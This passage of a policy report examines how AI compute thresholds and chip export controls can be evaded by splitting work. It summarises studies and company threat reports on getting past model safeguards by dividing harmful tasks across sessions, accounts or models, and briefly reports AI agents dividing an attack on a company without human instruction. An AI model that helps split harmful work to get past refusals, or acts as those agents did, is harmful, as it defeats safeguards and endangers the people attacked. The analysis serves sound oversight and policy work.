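The European rules are also unclear about parent models that the developer never releases. The AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product. So if C is the product and A and B generated its training data, A and B might be covered. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt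 because they keep it in-house. SB 53 avoids this question because it applies to developers that have trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not they release it.

### Companies that share the work

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result, as its provider, only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will therefore not make a company a provider.

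The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the main limit. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit. But the first company's model was below the limit, and the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so perhaps neither has to do anything. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding slightly less than a third. The Commission has some room to respond, because the fraction is only a guide, and work done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

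SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies but not their compute. A frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on a model to pass the limit of 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates together have revenue above $500 million a year, it is a large frontier developer and must also publish a safety framework. A corporate group therefore can't avoid the stricter duties by moving revenue to another subsidiary, but it may be able to avoid the compute limit by dividing the work on a model between subsidiaries. If one subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the limit, but neither subsidiary has passed it alone.

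New York's version is harder to avoid because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so two subsidiaries that planned the training together could count as one developer. The phrase looks like standard legal wording rather than a deliberate response to splitting, but it is the closest any of the three laws comes to a rule against dividing a training run among companies.

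Both state laws also prevent two companies with identical models from each claiming that its own model adds no marginal risk. The laws exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". Neither company can therefore use the other's model to claim the exclusion.

The gaps in California's rule may not give developers much reason to split. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that can afford such a training run. But the duties a developer would avoid by splitting are also light, because SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and report information. Few would accept a worse model to avoid writing documents that most large developers already publish. Developers would have more reason to split if a future law used the same count of computing power to decide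 who needs permission to train or release a model.

### Performance density in chip controls

The US government ran into a splitting problem with its export controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then produced versions with slower connections that did not need a licence. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the connection-speed test and relied on performance. With only a per-chip performance limit, buyers could have replaced a restricted chip with many smaller, weaker ones, so the Bureau added a second measure, performance density, to prevent this.

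The formulas are

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

and

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres.

The area used to calculate performance density includes only the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors. A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

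Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has an area of 826 square millimetres. Its performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its density is 4,992 / 826, or about 6.04. If a manufacturer split the same design into three equal chips, each would have a performance of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so the density would still be 6.04 and the chips would still be restricted.

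With four pieces, each chip would have a performance of 1,248, below the minimum of 1,600, so the rule would no longer apply. The rule needs some minimum because it would otherwise cover very small chips that are no use for large-scale AI. The density test therefore still allows splitting, but it forces buyers to use smaller pieces, which are more expensive to connect and run together.

It also gave manufacturers a reason to lower density by putting less performance on a large chip. Nvidia's H20 had a performance of 2,368 on 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. A second, less strict category began at a performance of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a performance of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 narrowly missed both. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for it anyway, partly because of its fast memory, which neither formula measures.

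The Bureau kept the density test when it changed its licensing policy in January 2026. It now considers applications to export chips to China case by case if a chip's performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously it generally refused applications for chips this powerful. One condition limits the total performance of a product shipped to China to half of what the seller ships to American customers. That limit applies to the sum of all shipments, so a seller can't avoid it by dividing an order among several buyers.

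Training compute has no ready equivalent of density. The closest would be capability per FLOP, which would make a distilled model stand out because it is unusually capable for the compute spent on it. But regulators would then have to measure capability, and would face the same difficulties companies have in their own tests.

### Training across cloud providers

Many developers rent their computing power from cloud providers, which can see work that regulators can't. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue for using these providers as intermediaries that would keep records, check what customers report and, in some cases, refuse service to customers who break the rules. Providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training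 a large model and to estimate how much compute it is using.

The Commission's guidelines include a formula that suits this purpose:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the fraction of that speed the customer actually uses. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses 40% of it. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

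If the customer has the same arrangement with three providers, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just over California's limit, but each provider records only a third of it. SB 53 still applies if all the compute goes into one model, because the law counts by model, but no provider has grounds to report a run above the limit. To detect the run, someone would have to collect all three providers' records and establish that they concern the same customer, who might have rented through different companies.

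Even a combined record doesn't prove there was a single run, since the customer might have trained three unrelated models. Heim and colleagues explain that providers can't currently verify more detailed properties, such as the type of training data, without access to the customer's code and data. A combined total above the limit is therefore a reason to ask questions that only the customer can answer.

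Heim and colleagues do address simpler forms of splitting. They focus on the company that operates the data centres rather than on each site, so a provider would add up work across its own buildings. They also include AI companies that run their own data centres, because these companies could otherwise avoid the scheme by having no outside provider. They consider international adoption essential for work spread across countries, because customers could move to places with weaker oversight.

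The US government had begun to build part of such a system. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report their training of highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending this to domestic customers, but the order ended in January 2025. Since then, methods for training a model across distant sites have improved. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that compute limits on models need accompanying rules for registering computing clusters.

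### Compute as a first filter

The case for compute limits doesn't require them to measure danger accurately. Koessler and colleagues, for example, want them only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Mistakes in that selection are acceptable if a second check corrects them, so the defence depends on whether the law includes a second check.

The EU has a second stage that can take a model out of the category or put one in. A provider whose model is over the limit can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because safeguards affect how it manages the risk, not whether the model is in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could therefore designate the distilled C from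 the earlier example, even at 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

The extra requirements apply to a model as soon as it crosses the limit, even if its provider fails to notify the Commission. If the Commission instead designates a model for its capabilities, the requirements apply only once the Commission informs the provider. A developer that stays below the limit by splitting therefore gains time, perhaps a lot of it if the Commission doesn't know what the model can do.

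California has no power to designate a model below its compute limit. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left that to future legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour a simple compute count, even if a more complicated rule would better catch models made from other models.

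Experts and EU governments have urged the European Commission to update its threshold, but as of April it had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

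Raising the limit would exempt less advanced models, but it would also make splitting easier. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a developer with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to divide it among at least 12 models to keep each one from exceeding the limit. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, two models would be enough. A model trained with half the compute would probably be much closer in capability to the undivided model than one trained with a twelfth of it.

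The filter also leaves out inference, the computing done when a finished model runs, as *Beyond Training* pointed out. About a third of the operations in the formula 6 × P × D come from running the model forward over the text, and using the finished model requires the same step. A dense model with 500 billion parameters therefore needs about 10^12 FLOP per token in use, so processing 60 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as its entire training. A developer could put less compute into training and run the model longer on each problem, or run many copies at once, without adding to the total that the law counts.

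The European rule includes some inference. If a model generates private training data for a new model before the new one is deployed, that compute counts towards the new model, but the same work done for a customer doesn't count. This is a sensible way to measure what went into a model, although it leaves out much of what a large group of agents can do.

The compute count ignores how heavily a model is used, but this is less serious for models already over the limit because their use can still come under review. The EU requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including its use. California requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. For models below the limit, the EU has to rely on designation, and California's requirements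 don't apply however many copies of the model are running.

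## Experiments on combining models

A user who spreads a task over several models gains nothing unless the set can do more than its best member, and the same goes for a developer that trains several models instead of one. If s(m) is the score of model m on some test, and s(G) is the score of a set of models G that someone uses together, then

gain = s(G) − the highest s(m) in G.

Testing each model alone is misleading when every model's score s(m) is below the threshold but the combined score s(G) is above it. A 5-point gain therefore matters only if the best model is within 5 points of the threshold, while a 40-point gain can take a set of models from far below it to far above it. Researchers have found gains of both sizes. The large gains came mainly from combining models that differ in what they refuse to do, and the small ones from combining models that differ only in skill.

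### Misuse with two models

Later work on divided misuse builds on an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). In the paper's formal set-up, a user who wants a harmful output has a set of models M. A test r gives r(o) = 1 if output o is what the user wants, and 0 otherwise. In each turn, the user looks at all the earlier prompts and outputs, picks a model from M and writes a prompt for it. The user succeeds if any output passes the test within N turns. When M contains one model, this is ordinary single-model misuse, so misuse of one model and misuse of several can be compared directly.

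The set-up must limit what the user can do alone, because someone who could already write the harmful output could ask any model to copy it, and every set of models would then count as dangerous. Jones and colleagues therefore consider users who need the process to run automatically, or who want something no human could produce. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

In the main experiment, models had to write a program that does a given job but contains a deliberate security flaw. The 300 examples came from 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each. Jones and colleagues paired three versions of Claude 3, which refused nearly all such requests, with five weaker open models, which mostly complied but often couldn't write a working program. They also tested each model alone, either with a single request or with the model doing every part of the divided task. The second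 baseline checked whether dividing the task helped even without another model.

The table gives success rates in percent. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, scored zero in both tests when used alone.

| Weaker model | Alone, single request | Alone, divided task | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
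| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Llama 2 70B and Opus are the clearest case. Neither exceeded 3.3% alone, but together they reached 42.7%, a gain of about 39 points. If a tester had set the limit at 10%, both models would have passed when tested separately. Mistral 7B reached a higher rate with Opus, but Mistral 7B alone would have failed that test. Mixtral gained only 6 points with Opus, which is about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. With Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model, Mixtral did slightly worse than alone.

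Jones and colleagues conclude that this kind of misuse will get worse as either model in a pair improves, but their data support this only loosely. Opus was the best partner for four of the five weaker models, but with every partner, Llama 2 13B did worse than the smaller Llama 2 7B, and Mixtral gained much less than the smaller Mistral 7B.

Jones and colleagues also relied on GPT-4 to judge whether each program worked and contained the flaw, because having security experts check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. An unreliable grader could shift all the rates, but to turn 3% into 43% it would have to grade the pair's programs very differently from those of single models. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also found large gains in other areas, including manipulative tweets and explicit images. In the version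 of *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they report that the improvement over single models was sometimes tenfold.

This experiment is better evidence about safeguards than about capability thresholds. Opus failed alone because it refused, and it probably had the skill to write the flawed programs. A capability test that didn't treat refusals as inability might therefore have detected that skill without a second model. The experiment is a more serious problem for a company that knows its model is capable and releases it because the safeguards seem sufficient. Those safeguards can work as intended, and users may still be able to get the harmful result with help from another company's model.

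In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how often seven AI agents completed 253 harmful tasks, whole or divided. The agents completed far more tasks when the tasks were divided, but completions did not simply rise with capability, since two leading models completed fewer than smaller models from the same families. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how useful models' answers were for 600 harmful aims when the work was spread over separate sessions. They found that the effect of splitting the work can grow with model size within two model families, but not consistently across families.

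### Teams of models on ordinary tasks

Research on ordinary work shows more clearly whether models fill gaps in each other's skills, because models rarely refuse such work. The gaps are often small. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the best of three leading models scored 88.4% on 615 business questions. Taking the best of the three answers to every question would raise the score to 92.8%. This gain of about 4.5 points is an upper limit, because it assumes that someone always knows which answer is best.

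The gain is larger on a mathematics benchmark, but much of it comes from running one model repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) counted how many of 290 difficult problems models had ever solved. The best single run solved 29%. GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs, and all the models together solved 57%. GPT-5's repeated runs therefore account for 17 of the 28 percentage points between the best single run and all the models together.

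These scores are out of date, but the overlap in which problems the models solved is still informative. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group of runs had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that nothing else had, which Epoch AI thinks is probably because it alone could search the web. If so, most of the problems that only one model solved were solved because of a tool, which supports testing models with tools attached, as some company frameworks do.

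The highest-scoring models may be poor at covering each other's weaknesses. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that the strongest models are often the most similar and probably share blind spots. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), combining GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro added at most about 0.6 points to the better model's score, while including a less similar model with specialised training added about 2.7. Weaker models can together match a stronger one if they make different mistakes. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) found that, when predicting which parts of a text readers pay attention to, the average of four models narrowly beat a fifth model that was better than each of the four alone.

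Teams also use more computing power. Five agents talking for three rounds make about 15 calls to a model, so a fair comparison would give a single model the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single models with repeated attempts or a matched budget. Only one of the nine favoured teams on average. In the study by Choi and colleagues, for instance, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, but a simple vote among five separate attempts reached 74.7%.

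Other comparisons had similar results. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget, unless the single agent had trouble using all the text it was given. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute only tied with a single agent, at 73.9%.

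Debate can reduce accuracy because agents talk each other out of correct answers as well as wrong ones. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in one round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model, accuracy changes in each round by

(1 − p) × a − p × b,

which is negative if p is greater than a / (a + b). If a is 20% and b is 10%, debate therefore hurts any group that starts out more than two-thirds right.

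If every agent receives the same information, conversation can't add any, although the extra thinking may still help. Conversation can add information when the agents know different things. Suppose three agents each see one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two coins reveal nothing about the answer, but all three determine it, so a tester who checked every agent and every pair would find no ability to answer the question. This is a small example of the joint term, the part of a set's danger that exists only in combination. Real models don't always manage to combine what they know, though. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided evidence among agents running an open model, their debate did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

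According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams of models tend to help when work divides into parallel pieces, but can do worse than one agent when each step depends closely on the last.

The results for Fugu, a commercial product, are harder to reconcile with the poor results for teams. Its developer, Sakana AI, trained a language model to choose among other models and coordinate them. In June 2026, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* reported that the strongest version matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview on leading benchmarks, although it could not call on either model. The current version has the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks without calling on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. A specialised version scored 86.9% on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym, comparable to Mythos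 Preview's score.

A set of models can thus match a model it doesn't contain, and a threshold on single models would miss this. Following export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Sakana AI also advertises Fugu as a way to get top performance without the risk of such controls. Restricting the strongest models can evidently create demand for combinations, even if customers only want a reliable service.

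It is less clear how far Fugu exceeds the best model in its pool. In one of Sakana AI's tests, an agent repeatedly improved the training of a small model. Fugu's final error score averaged 0.9774 ± 0.0019, against 0.9781 for the best of three single models, so the difference was smaller than the variation between Fugu's own runs. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), the standard version of Fugu picks one model for each request, so its advantage comes from choosing the model well, not from models working together. Fugu is also sold as one product, so an assessor could test it as a single system.

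### Repeated attempts by weaker models

A user without access to a strong model might instead let a weaker one try many times. This helps if failures are partly bad luck, but not if the model lacks a necessary skill. In *CurveShift* (2026), older models solved 3.8% of hard problems per attempt. If every problem gave them the same 3.8% chance and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would solve

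1 − 0.962^10 ≈ 32%.

In fact they solved 7.0%, while newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt. The older models kept failing on the same problems.

When a model still fails after many attempts, either it produced a correct answer that nobody selected, which better checking can fix, or it never produced one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a lack of correct answers caused most of the remaining failures on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. A second model with different skills might supply those answers, but more attempts by the same model probably wouldn't.

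For models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that taking the most common answer from separate attempts worked better than spending the same number of tokens on having the model criticise and rewrite its answer (three rounds of this take seven calls, including the first answer). An assessor who tests a model only once per problem may therefore underestimate what a user can get from it by trying repeatedly, even without another model.

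### Small models and isolated parts

Small models do much better when someone has already divided a long task into simple steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), researchers had fairly small models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in a version that takes more than a million moves. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps would normally fail after about 100 steps. The researchers gave the models one minimal step at a time and used votes to correct errors, which let them finish without a mistake.

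A simplified calculation shows why voting is effective. If each vote is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of seven votes is wrong about once in three million steps. The chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is then about 71%, compared with practically zero with one vote per step. But more votes don't help if the models all make the same mistake.

The Towers of Hanoi has a known solution method, so the researchers knew how to divide the work. In an unfamiliar task, working out the right division may be the hardest part. This point was central to a dispute about software security in April 2026. Anthropic had described serious flaws that Mythos found in widely used programs. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* says the security company gave small, cheap models the short pieces of code that contained some of these flaws. According to *Are Mythos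 cyber capabilities overstated?*, all eight models identified one flaw, but only one model fully identified another. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* adds that one model did well on the first flaw but judged the code containing the second to be safe.

AISLE acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether the models could find flaws in a whole codebase. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test closer to that, in which three leading models and two open ones searched larger amounts of code for two of the flaws. None found either flaw without very revealing hints.

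The two sets of results are compatible if most of the difficulty lies in deciding where to look. In that case, a small model can do most of the work by volume while a person or a stronger system supplies the essential skill. An assessment of what a set of models can do therefore needs to include the person or system that divides the task. A test that gives each model a prepared piece doesn't measure that step.

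### Splitting a training run

A developer that splits its training to stay below a compute threshold also has to accept weaker models, and scaling laws allow a rough estimate of how much weaker. These laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, give the best-known one, the Chinchilla law, as

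L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

The cost of halving a run follows in four steps:

1. Assume that α and β are equal, as they approximately are. The best use of a budget is then to increase N and D in proportion.
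2. Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, so it grows as N².
3. The reducible loss falls as 1 / N^α, which is the same as 1 / C^(α/2).
4. Halving C therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(α/2).

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimated exponents between 0.191 and 0.313 for several families of public models. With these values, halving the compute raises the reducible loss by about 7% to 11%. The table applies the same formula to other divisions.

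| Number of equal runs | Compute for each run | Increase in each model's reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One-half | 7–11% |
| 4 | One-quarter | 14–24% |
| 12 | One-twelfth | 27–48% |

The table supports the earlier point that a higher compute threshold makes splitting easier, since dividing a budget between two models weakens each one much less than dividing it among twelve. A 7% to 11% increase in loss is also easy to offset, because doubling training efficiency cancels it. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the law doesn't predict when a model will gain or lose a particular dangerous skill.

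Using both models together may recover some of the performance lost by splitting compute between them. In an ensemble, several models predict each word and the developer combines their predictions. Combining two equal models has to remove about 6% to 10% of each one's reducible loss (1 − 1 / 2^(α/2)) for the pair to beat a single model with the same total compute.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three models with larger single models at equal training compute. Most of the ensembles lost, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. An ensemble benefits from disagreement among its members, and in public models this disagreement shrinks more slowly with size than the loss does, with exponents of about 0.12 to 0.20. If both trends continue, an ensemble eventually beats the larger model. On specialised material such as chess games, mathematical proofs and chemical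 notation, disagreement was sometimes several times higher, and some ensembles already won. Dangerous knowledge is often specialised too, so a comparison on general text could underestimate what an ensemble adds.

A shortage of data also favours ensembles, because a single large model starts to memorise text that it sees repeatedly. Baron and colleagues found that at least two models are the best choice once compute exceeds about

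1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP,

where U is the number of different tokens available. For 100 million tokens this is about 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP. For the 20 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a large model, it would be about 2.6 × 10^29, or 2,600 times California's limit. Their experiments stopped at 400 million tokens and 10^20 FLOP, so the second figure is a very long extrapolation. It suggests that scarce data doesn't yet give the largest developers a reason to train ensembles, unless they are short of data in a particular field.

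Running an ensemble of n models also normally takes n times the computing power of running one. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid this for one common method, which draws each token from the average of the models' predictions. Choosing one model at random for each token produces the same distribution of text with about as much computing power as a single model needs.

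To save on training, a developer could train one model part of the way and then continue training it in two directions. But the two versions would share many mistakes. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that models which share the first half of their training lose about 63% of the disagreement that separately trained models would have. The shared training would also count towards the compute of both versions.

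Merging averages the weights of several models to create a single model, whereas an ensemble averages their predictions. Two separately trained models can store the same skill in different places. Suppose the first unit in one model responds to chemistry and the second to music, while in the other model these are swapped. Averaging the weights mixes the two skills in both units and can destroy them. Merging is therefore much more reliable for models that share most of their training, but there is less to gain from merging them. Results on ensembles don't show how much a developer would gain by merging, even though European law counts the compute of every model in the merge.

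Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of older ones, avoids the problem of matching weights but also takes compute. One common form trains a small model on long worked solutions, which *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found to be 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers. At equal compute for training and use, a larger model with ordinary training was usually more efficient, though distillation consistently helped on open-ended tasks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes the usual purpose of distillation as using compute to get a strong model that takes less compute to run.

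### From test scores to catastrophic harm

Answers to most of these tests are quick and cheap to check, which makes repeated attempts and large pools of models look more useful than they would be for some dangerous projects. A programmer can run ten suggestions in a minute to find the one that works. If each check takes a month in a laboratory, finding it takes five and a half months on average and uses money and materials that may attract attention. The gain from a pool of models therefore depends on the time and expense of checking, which benchmarks leave out.

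Average scores can also make combinations look safer than they are. A second model that adds only half a point to a general score might supply the one step that a weapons project lacked. Research on ordinary tasks is good evidence that teams of models seldom produce large general gains with equal compute, but an attacker needs to succeed at only one task and may be willing to use ten times the compute.

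Even in the misuse experiments, success meant an output that passed a grader or a change inside a test environment. Nobody had to obtain materials, learn laboratory skills, keep the work secret or recover from a failed attempt over several months. A 43% success rate at producing flawed programs can't be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe, or even to determine whether two models together would cross a company's threshold for biological weapons.

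A more direct experiment would give comparable groups of people a safe substitute for a dangerous project. One group would use the best single model, another would use several models that each fall below the threshold, and a third would use no AI. The difference between the first two groups' results would estimate the gain from combining models, after accounting for the effort of dividing and checking the work. Such a trial would be expensive to repeat for every plausible set of models, and its result could change with the next release.

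## Reports of split work in real use

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. Several from 2025 and 2026 describe one person or group dividing harmful work among sessions, accounts or models. In July 2026, AI agents also divided an attack on a company among themselves without any human telling them to.

### Sessions and accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded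 a working weapon.

An Iranian actor developed surveillance malware through free accounts belonging to 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the actor split the job into smaller pieces. That fits the experiments on divided tasks by Kothamasu and colleagues. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller requests, so it's unclear how much splitting the job helped the actor.

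The two actors weakened the safeguards that a company relies on once a model has crossed a capability threshold. Neither actor kept a model below a threshold.

Sometimes no part of the work looks harmful. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the threat activity consisted of requests that could easily have been innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. A reviewer who judged these requests one at a time could reasonably allow most of them.

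The number of accounts someone uses is weak evidence of whether they are hiding anything. OpenAI banned a set of accounts whose Korean-language operators were developing malware, and they seemed to use each account for one technical job. They may have wanted to conceal the whole project, or they may have been a team with different jobs. In Anthropic's report, a Russian team that worked on software for attack drones had nine accounts but used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

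### Several models

By October 2025, OpenAI was increasingly banning people who appeared to use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says these people may use different models at different points in their work.

Often the models do different jobs. A Chinese studio ran a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps, according to Anthropic. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people. Another company's model suggested replies for the studio's hired workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. The fraud wasn't visible in any one conversation, and no AI company saw all of it. But the studio needed both text and pictures, so it would probably have used several models even if nobody had been watching.

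Other users changed models because of refusals. One platform served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and it sent a competitor's model the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. Staff at the Chinese developer Zhipu, who were trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of American models, gave up on Claude Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model. They did so expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

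The Zhipu case is unusually good evidence of motive. Companies put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so a capability threshold can push some users towards models below it. That isn't necessarily a failure. When a researcher planned risky experiments on avian influenza, Anthropic's safeguards confined the work to two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. The researcher lost capability by switching, and this loss is S in the earlier comparison. The loss may have been much smaller on the scientists' platform, because the substitute was a rival's model, and Anthropic couldn't see what help it gave.

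These users switched from one model to another, whereas Jones and colleagues combined two models. A person who switches to a more permissive model gets only what that model can do. None of these cases is evidence that two models together gave someone a catastrophic capability that neither could have supplied alone.

### Copying through thousands of accounts

The largest published counts concern distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic's September report added more companies and much larger counts. All the counts below are approximate or minimum figures.

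| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | No separate count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | No separate count |
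| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million in 17 days | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days | 1,500 |

These figures suggest that a limit on each account would achieve little. At its peak, Alibaba's operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. A daily limit of 500 would have restricted it, but 6,000 accounts could have made the same number of exchanges within that limit. In February, Anthropic described a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests, fewer than six a day per account, so no limit on volume could have stopped it without also stopping ordinary customers.

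The developers had reasons unrelated to capability thresholds for using many accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so they had to disguise any use of it, and with thousands of accounts they could continue after Anthropic banned some of them.

Under the European compute threshold, though, a developer that copies Claude can benefit from Claude's training without adding that compute to its own total. Anthropic also found that a copied model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. But saving time and money is a sufficient reason to copy a competitor, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that any of these developers did it to stay below a compute threshold.

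The counts come from a competitor's accusations. Fortune (2026) reported the February figures as allegations and raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but it also uses the cases to argue for export controls on chips, which would hurt the same companies. Some of the exchanges may also never have become training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and gave the customers Claude's answers. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but part of Moonshot's total may have been used only to answer customers.

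Google has made a similar accusation on a smaller scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. The report attributes such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called the report a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero.

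### What one company can see

Each company sees only the traffic to its own models. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals planning a mass attack had probably used AI to find a previously unknown software flaw and write code to exploit it. Google recognised the style of the code but didn't believe Gemini had written it. Google could examine the code, but the conversations that produced it were presumably in another company's records, if anyone had kept them.

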